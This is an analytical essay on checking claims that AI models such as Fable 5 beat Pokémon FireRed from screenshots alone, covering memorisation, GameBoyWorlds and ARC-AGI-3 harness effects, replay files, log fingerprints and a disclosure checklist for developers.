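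The tester has to check that each version can be finished, because moving a town could put an item behind the obstacle the player needs it to remove. A person who has never played FireRed should also try both the original and the new map. If the newcomer finds them about equally hard, a large slowdown in the model's play on the new map is much better evidence that it relied on memory of the original.

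### GameBoyWorlds

*GameBoyWorlds* contains the closest published comparison, though only one of its two tracks uses unfamiliar games.

The track with 500 short tasks uses official games from five series, including Pokémon Red and Crystal. The agent sees unmarked grey frames of 160 by 144 pixels and chooses one button press at a time, up to 75 per task. Each task starts from a saved position and has a goal such as reading a sign, catching a creature or hitting a switch with a bomb. One copy of the model sets intermediate goals and criticises failures, another presses the buttons, and both are given the game's name.

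Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, completing 49.3% of the tasks. No model exceeded 22% on the Deja Vu point-and-click adventures, while GPT-5 Mini reached 84% on Bomberman Pocket. The models were fairly good at using menus but often bad at walking up to a person or object and facing it. These results are useful evidence about how well models read a small screen, but weak evidence about Fable 5, because the researchers tested smaller and cheaper models.

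The other track asks an agent to finish two ROM hacks, Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism. Brown is built on Red and has the same visual style, but its towns, roads and caves are new. The comparison between Red and Brown therefore resembles the one between versions A and C above. The quiz confirms that models know much less about the hacks:

| Game | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
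|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 97% | 100% | 60% | 92% |
| Brown (hack of Red) | 8% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Crystal (official) | 93% | 100% | 61% | 94% |
| Prism (hack of Crystal) | 16% | 29% | 16% | 15% |

Even the low scores may overstate how much the models have learned, since some answers are easy to guess. For example, "firewood" is the answer to a question about what the player must collect to light a fireplace in Prism.

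Hu had proposed a similar quiz to find out whether Anthropic trained its models specially on Pokémon. This one covers Red instead of FireRed and doesn't include Fable 5, but it counts against special training because OpenAI's model did slightly better than Anthropic's and a small Google model came close. Training on public guides is enough to explain those results.

The researchers then had Gemini 3.6 Flash play Red and Brown with the same, more elaborate agent. In Red, its plan on the first frame was to trigger Professor Oak's scene by trying to leave town. Within 100 rounds of planning and action, it had chosen a creature, beaten its rival, reached Viridian City and visited the shop that hands over the parcel. In Brown, the player has to walk south to the next town to get a creature. The agent spent its first 100 steps in the starting town, talking to people in the houses and never trying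 to leave, and then got stuck in a loop.

The comparison uses the same model and agent on games with similar graphics, so it is better evidence than Hu's that memory matters. It still isn't a clean measurement, because the first creature is farther away in Brown and the researchers apparently played each game once. Memory wasn't enough for Red either, where the agent later forgot that it already had a creature and kept trying to choose another.

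This agent never reads the game's memory, but it doesn't meet the strict definition of vision-only because a conventional search program computes the character's path. The model labels each kind of tile from the picture once, and the agent stores the labels. The agent still failed on Brown, which suggests that its main problem there was that it didn't know where to go.

The researchers conclude that even frontier models can't play through games like Pokémon without such human-made help. That conclusion is too broad for the models they tested. They didn't test Fable 5, which had already won FireRed's first badge with Hu's much simpler harness.

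### How secrecy wears out

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep some games unfamiliar by making three of VideoGameBench's ten test games secret and running them on a private server. The secret games are about as hard as the public ones. Developers can't tune a harness for a game they can't identify, so the secret games are meant to reward agents that can adapt to a new game.

A model may have learned a game in training even if the benchmark keeps the title secret. The benchmark consists of popular games from the 1990s, so the model's training data may include several guides to a secret game, and the model could recognise it from the title screen. Secrecy only limits what the harness's developer can prepare.

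Keeping a game secret also becomes less effective the more it is used to test models. Each test of a model that runs on a company's servers sends that company pictures of the game. Developers who never see the screen can still learn which changes help by comparing scores from repeated submissions. The organisers can slow this by limiting submissions and withholding detailed logs, but then outsiders have less evidence to check the results.

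Publishing details of a test on an unfamiliar game shortens the time the test stays useful. The paper on *GameBoyWorlds* explains where to find the first creature in Brown, which its agent did not know, and prints sample quiz questions with their answers. Hu has published a video of the Team Rocket run and the harness's code. Publishing these details was right, because readers need them to check the work. But a future model may train on them, and its score would then no longer show how it handles an unknown game.

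A tester can avoid most of this by creating a new map after each model's release and publishing it only when the test is over. A company could still train its models on thousands of rearranged maps, but that would teach them to explore rather than recite a route, and the test is meant to measure exploring.

### Whether remembering the game counts against the claim

Hu sums up the problem as "a clean input channel is not a clean knowledge state" and compares the run to a closed-book exam taken by a student who has memorised the textbook. Hu doesn't accuse Anthropic of making a false statement, though, because the company's claim was about the harness, not what Fable 5 already knew.

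There is a good case for not counting what a model learned in training against the claim at all, since people also use what they know. Someone who played Pokémon Red as a child will find much of FireRed familiar, and we would still say they are playing by looking at the screen. The line between general knowledge of such games and memory of the specific game is no sharper for people than for models.

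Anthropic also compared Fable 5 with its own earlier models, which probably learned from many of the same guides. Those earlier models struggled with FireRed even with additional tools, so training on text about the game wasn't enough to finish it.

These arguments support the claim as Anthropic worded it, but not the broader conclusion that Fable 5 could do as well in a game it had never read about. An experienced human player's speed in FireRed wouldn't support that conclusion about the player either. Many readers will take the caption's phrase "with vision alone" to mean that the model found its way by looking. Hu has the same reservation about GPT's win on Red and Gemini's on Blue, and the quiz results suggest the reservation is fair.

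Fable 5 may have done better in FireRed than earlier Claude models because of better vision, better reasoning or a more detailed memory of the guides. Running Fable 5 and an older Claude model on the same newly rearranged map, with the same harness, would help to separate these explanations. If Fable 5 still did much better, a more detailed memory of Kanto, the region where FireRed takes place, would be an unlikely explanation.

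## Replays, outside testing and disclosure in disputed results

Evidence of whether Fable 5 finished FireRed in June 2026 has to come from records of that run or from someone running the same harness again, because watching the model play an unfamiliar game can't show what happened in a past run. The simplest record is a list of the buttons the harness pressed, which anyone with the game could replay in an emulator.

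### How a replay works

An emulated game is normally deterministic. If sₖ is the complete state of the emulated console at frame k, bₖ is the set of buttons held down during that frame, and F is the emulator, then

sₖ₊₁ = F(sₖ, bₖ).

The same starting state and the same presses therefore lead to the same ending. A developer who wants others to be able to reproduce a run has to publish four things:

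1. A fingerprint (cryptographic hash) of the game file, which identifies the game without the developer having to distribute it. Hu's repetition of the FireRed run lacks this kind of record.
2. The emulator's name, version and settings. Two emulators may take slightly different times over the same operation.
3. The starting state, preferably a console at power-on with no saved game. If the run starts from a save, the checker also needs to know where the save came from.
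4. Every press, with the frames on which it began and ended. The order alone isn't enough, because random events in FireRed depend partly on timing. The same press one frame later may bring out a different wild creature.

The checker runs the emulator to see whether the game reaches the credits. If the developer also publishes a hash of the console's memory every few thousand frames, the first mismatch shows where a faulty replay went wrong.

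The file of button presses is small. The Game Boy Advance has ten buttons and draws about 60 frames a second, so at two bytes a frame, 25 hours of play would take up about 11 megabytes. The replay can also run much faster than the original because it doesn't have to wait for a model to answer.

Speedrunners have long used files that record a player's button presses. On TASVideos, the site for tool-assisted speedruns, a player submits this file and a judge plays it back before the site publishes the run. People who play on real consoles usually have no such file, so moderators study video of the game and sometimes of the player's hands.

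A replay proves that the button presses finish the game, but not who chose them or what that player could see. For example, TASVideos has a FireRed run whose makers openly used emulator tools that no live player has. That run would replay just as well if someone presented it as the work of an AI model.

The racing game TrackMania saves each driver's steering in a replay file. In 2021, several disputed records replayed correctly, but other players noticed unnatural patterns in the steering and worked out that some drivers had slowed the game down while recording. Timing might give a similar clue in FireRed. If a harness leaves the game running while the model computes its next moves, the button presses come in bursts with long pauses between them, though a forger could add those pauses.

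A replay also can't show that the model succeeded on its first try. Makers of tool-assisted runs repeatedly reload earlier save states and keep only the best version of each section, but the finished file plays as one continuous game. A harness that reloaded after every lost battle could produce the same kind of file.

For a vision-only claim, a replay is most useful for recreating every picture the game displayed. A checker can compare those pictures with the images in the run log. The checker can also read the character's true position at any turn and see whether the model's notes were more accurate than it could have worked out from the picture.

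### Connecting the presses to the model

The developer also has to release the complete run log to show that the model chose the presses. The checker audits each request as usual, comparing its image with the replayed frame, and confirms that the presses in the reply match those in the replay.

A log can pass all these checks and still be false. Suppose a developer included the game's coordinates in every request to the model, then deleted them from the saved requests and left the replies unchanged. The pictures, replies and button presses would still match. Three other kinds of evidence make this tampering harder to hide.

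**Fingerprints of the log.** The harness can compute a running hash during play,

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, aₜ),

where xₜ is the message, aₜ the reply and H the hash function. If the developer posts the latest value on a public site every hour, any later change to turn 500 will also change every value after it. The fingerprint has to be public before anyone disputes the result, because it can show only that the log has stayed the same since then. It can't show that the log was accurate, since a dishonest harness could remove the coordinates before computing the hash. Anthropic has published no fingerprint for the FireRed run. If it published one now, it would rule out changes from today but not changes since June.

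A laboratory that wants to keep most of a log private could publish a fingerprint of each turn, let an outsider choose turns at random afterwards, and release only those. If a share ε of the turns contains hidden game data, a sample of n turns misses all of them with a probability of about

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If 1% of turns contain a leak, a random sample of 300 turns has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if only ten turns in a run of 18,000 contain a leak, a sample of that size would miss all ten about 85% of the time. Ten turns can matter because a leaked coordinate can stay in the model's notes.

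The company that runs the model can compare the developer's log with what its own servers received. If it still has the records, this would expose a developer who deleted coordinates from the log after the run. Anthropic keeps customers' traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. Under that policy, the records of Hu's run from 13 July would normally have been deleted by mid-August. Anthropic also promises to use the data only for safety-related purposes, which may not include resolving a dispute about a Pokémon run.

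Anthropic may have kept the records of its own run for longer. But it made the model, ran the harness and controls the servers, so its confirmation would mostly repeat its original claim. A provider's confirmation is stronger evidence when someone else wrote the harness, as Joel Zhang did for Gemini, although Google still had an interest in a good result. Providers could also sign a receipt for each request when it arrives, and the developer could keep these receipts after the provider deletes its records.

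Outsiders can also send saved requests to the same model again. The new replies will vary, but if the log is genuine, the original reply came from the same random process and should not stand out among them.

Suppose a checker picks 200 turns in caves at random and sends each saved request nine more times, giving ten replies per turn including the original. The checker uses the true map to score each reply by how much closer its button presses would bring the character to the exit, and breaks ties at random. In a genuine log, the original reply should come first in about one turn in ten, or 20 of the 200, with a standard deviation of about four. If the developer had removed coordinates from the saved requests, the model would have had them for the original replies but not for the new ones. The original replies might then come first in 60 turns, which would almost never happen by chance.

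The 1,800 new requests would cost less than $400 at Fable 5's full price if they were as long as Hu's. The test is weaker if the model had copied the coordinates into its notes, because it could use them in the new replies too. The checker could still see the coordinates in the log and ask where they came from.

Resubmission works only while the model is available and unchanged. Companies retire models, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for a time before restoring it. Fable 5's safeguards also pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8, though this is unlikely to affect Pokémon and Anthropic tells users when it happens. Some harnesses also carry the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and a fair test would have to resend it even though outsiders, including the checker, can't read it.

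### A 99.95% score without screenshots

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* opens with Anthropic's FireRed claim and the question of how crucial the harness was to it. Strands is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its developers used it to run Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without stated rules, and reported 99.95%, compared with an existing score of 30.16% for the same model.

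The harness wrote each puzzle's grid to a file as text, gave the agent no images, and added every board to a history file. The agent, Opus 5, searched the history, ran shell commands and Python scripts, and wrote its next actions to another file for the harness to carry out. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

This is good evidence that a harness can greatly change a model's score, but it isn't evidence about vision. Strands also uses the word "minimal" for a harness with a shell and access to files, so readers can't infer much from that word about what a harness includes.

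ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, has rules for this kind of result. Its testing policy describes two harnesses of its own. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets them carry notes forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing long conversations. ARC Prize labels the two sets of scores and reports them separately. Strands is therefore wrong to suggest that official tests use no harness.

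The foundation also limits what counts as a verified score:

- ARC Prize recognises only results on its hidden test set, through its own process.
- The full solution has to be open source, and releasing the weights alone isn't enough. ARC Prize reviews the code and runs it from a notebook that has to finish within 12 hours.
- For ARC-AGI-3, the scores on the public and hidden games have to be within 15 percentage points of each other. A system that scored 99.95% on the public games would need about 85% on the hidden ones.
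- Tools such as code execution and web search are off by default in ARC Prize's own tests of models, and it declares any that it turns on.
- Staff and board members with an interest in a laboratory take no part in decisions about testing it. ARC Prize does accept donations from laboratories, which it discloses.

Strands' result covers 25 games, the same number as the public set, and its post doesn't mention a hidden test. ARC Prize lists results like this separately on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which consists mostly of scores on public games that developers reported themselves and the foundation didn't check. Strands wasn't on it in late November 2026. Scores near 100% on the public games are no longer unusual. One system on the list has 100.0% at a cost of $2,986, another has 99.9% for $654, and Rodionov's has 99.0% for $400.

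Strands points out that it published its code, unlike NVIDIA (2026), which reported 100% with the same model. This is an advantage because outsiders can rerun the agent on the public games and check whether its shell could reach the games' source code, a question Strands doesn't discuss in its post. They would still need ARC Prize to test the agent on the hidden games.

ARC Prize has good reason to separate results from different harnesses. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a harness people tailored to it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The community list includes an entry by ARC Prize itself that scored 95.3% with what it calls "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness".

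General-purpose settings can matter almost as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness for about $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports 99.9% for $18,817 with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness.

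News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. TNW admits making this mistake in its launch coverage. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with earlier Claude models is fairer in one respect, because Anthropic states that the harnesses differed and that the older models had more help. But readers can't tell how much the harnesses differed.

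ARC Prize also publishes replays of the games that models played in its tests. On their own, these replays have the same weakness as a replay of FireRed. They are much stronger evidence because an outside organisation ran the tests with public code, so readers don't have to rely on the model's maker for the information that the replays leave out.

ARC Prize's process also has limits. It normally uses a single run, so it doesn't measure how much luck affects the result. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, below the $26,000 for Astra. It requires the companies it tests to keep none of the data, which protects the hidden games but leaves the provider with no record if someone later disputes a result. FireRed can't be a hidden test because every model has probably been trained on text about it.

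### What outsiders can rerun with Lumine 2

The developers of Lumine 2, the agent that finished Cyberpunk 2077 from screen pixels, released much more than Strands did because they could also release the model. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) lists the weights, data, software and training recipe as part of the release. No company can withdraw the model from people who have downloaded it, which removes one of the main obstacles to resubmitting old requests.

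Outsiders still can't replay the exact run as they could in an emulator, because Cyberpunk 2077 runs in real time on an ordinary PC, where small differences in timing soon change what happens. But they can start new runs and count how many succeed. That would fill an important gap, since Faisal notes that the published material gives no success rates or numbers of retries, and that nobody had independently reproduced the results by 4 December. Ten full attempts at 23.7 hours each would take one computer about ten days.

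Outside testers need a fast computer. Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026) reports that the developers have confirmed the model on only two chips, the RTX 5090 and the H100. The agent chooses an action every 200 milliseconds, and each step takes an average of 136 milliseconds on a version of the RTX 5090, so a much slower card would fall behind the game. Testers should also use the original weights, because an unofficial compressed version may play differently.

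The same page lists what the model receives: five screenshots a second, a task instruction and a system prompt written for each game. A checker should read the Cyberpunk 2077 prompt first, because it could contain advice about the story. The agent's key presses and mouse clicks go to the whole computer, not just the game, so the checker should record the full screen to confirm that the agent never opens anything else. The game also displays markers that lead the player to the next objective. These are a legitimate part of the screenshots, but FireRed offers much less help of that kind.

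Lumine 2 also finished Phantom Liberty, an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077 that Zou says the model never saw in training. Outsiders can search the released data for footage of the expansion, but the search may be inconclusive because the release contains 8,788 hours of play and the training used more than 10,000. The developers also started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a general model that may have read about the expansion. Retraining Lumine 2 without material that might cover the expansion would be a stronger test, but the original training used 256 H100s.

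### A disclosure list

Anthropic is very unlikely to release Fable 5's weights, and a check of the FireRed claim doesn't require them. The doubts are mostly about the harness and the way Anthropic conducted the run. A useful disclosure would include:

- **Exact inputs and tools.** This means the full instructions, a complete captured message, a description of every tool, and the provider's settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows why the settings belong here. The two settings retained the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long histories.
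- **Attempts and selection.** The developer should count abandoned runs too, and explain how it chose the run it presents. A model that finishes the game in one attempt out of ten has a 96% chance of finishing at least once in 30 attempts.
- **Human interventions.** Each reload, hint or change to the harness needs a turn number.
- **Turns, button presses, time and cost.** One of these can't stand in for the others.
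- **Code and logs.** The code should be the version that played, and the logs should come with the fingerprints and press file for a replay.

Karten and colleagues came close to this standard when they ran their Continual Harness on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. They ran each game once, without choosing the best results, and stopped a run if the agent used more than 5,000 actions, spent more than $100 or needed over five times as many actions as a human on a level. They also published traces and replay videos.

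The Continual Harness results show why a report needs several measures. A rival harness with the same model completed 70 levels, compared with 64 for Continual Harness. But on the levels it completed, the rival used an average of 15.3 times as many actions as a human, while Continual Harness used 1.48 times as many and got more than twice the rival's score.

Applied to three Pokémon runs, the list gives this result:

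| Item | Anthropic's FireRed claim | Hu's repetition | Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run on Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of play | Whole game | First badge | Whole game |
| Inputs | "Only raw game screenshots"; no sample message | Screenshot, notes and fixed text, all in the run log | Described in Google's technical report |
| Tools | "Minimal" harness without navigation aids; no list | Button presses and rewriting of notes | Described, including helpers for routes and boulders |
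| Attempts and selection | Not stated | One run with Fable 5, with a cap of 2,000 turns | Second playthrough, after a longer first one |
| Human interventions | Not stated | None reported during the run | Harness already in its final form |
| Turns, presses, time and cost | Not stated | 2,000 turns, about 3.3 presses each, 6 h 45 min, $73.50 | 406.5 hours |
| Code and logs | None | Code, run log and frames, but not the game's version | Livestream; apparently no complete run log |

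Hu's disclosure is by far the best, but the run covers only about a tenth of the story. Google's report describes a full playthrough in enough detail to show that it wasn't vision-only. Anthropic makes the strongest claim of the three with the least evidence. OpenAI provides even less evidence for a similar feat. Its post on ARC-AGI-3 settings mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, in a sentence that doesn't describe the harness.

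### How much it is fair to ask

Anthropic presented the FireRed run as an illustration on a launch page, not as a benchmark score, and it would be unreasonable to expect a full audit of every demonstration. However, the price of a long run is not a serious obstacle for a large laboratory. The more plausible estimate for a complete vision-only game of FireRed is about $670 at public prices, and the game would take about two and a half days at Hu's pace. A much less reliable estimate of $5,800 is still below the $10,000 that ARC Prize allows for one run.

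A better reason for caution about disclosure is that a laboratory's harness may use unreleased features, which a full run log would reveal. But the numbers of attempts, turns and interventions reveal almost nothing about the tooling, and Anthropic could have stated all three in a sentence.

Google DeepMind documented a demonstration much more fully in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. According to the report, the agents played on Easy difficulty in a randomly generated world, controlled their characters through a standard programming library and died 605 times in 27 hours and 14 minutes. Researchers could pause or stop the run but had no reason to step in. Because the researchers disclosed the use of the library, readers can tell that the result provides little evidence about vision.

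### The cheapest sufficient check

The easiest sufficient check for hidden game data would be for Anthropic to let an outside tester run its harness and record the requests it sends to the model. The tester would supply the computer, the emulator and the game file, and would use the public version of Fable 5. Anthropic could keep the code private under a confidentiality agreement, as long as the tester could publish the findings.

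The tester wouldn't have to play the whole game, because the main question is what the program sends to the model. But a harness may behave differently in different places, so the test should start from saved games in a town, a dark cave and a boulder puzzle. Three stretches of 500 turns each would cost about $55 at the average price Hu paid. The tester would need to audit the captured requests and also rule out a hidden navigator, by inspecting the list of tools and checking that the emulator received every button press in the model's replies and no other input.

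This check wouldn't rule out the possibility that Anthropic gave the tester a different harness from the one it used in June. To address this, Anthropic could show the tester the original run log, and the tester could confirm that the harness produces the same messages from the same frames and replies. The captured requests also wouldn't prove that the June run reached the credits. A press file would prove it, if Anthropic recorded one, and Anthropic could release that file without revealing anything about the harness.

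The tester's independence matters as well. Anthropic would be paying for the test or at least making it possible, so it shouldn't be able to suppress a bad result. The test could follow ARC Prize's policy. When ARC Prize tests a model that is already public, it publishes the result within 30 days of finishing, and no sponsor can delay it.
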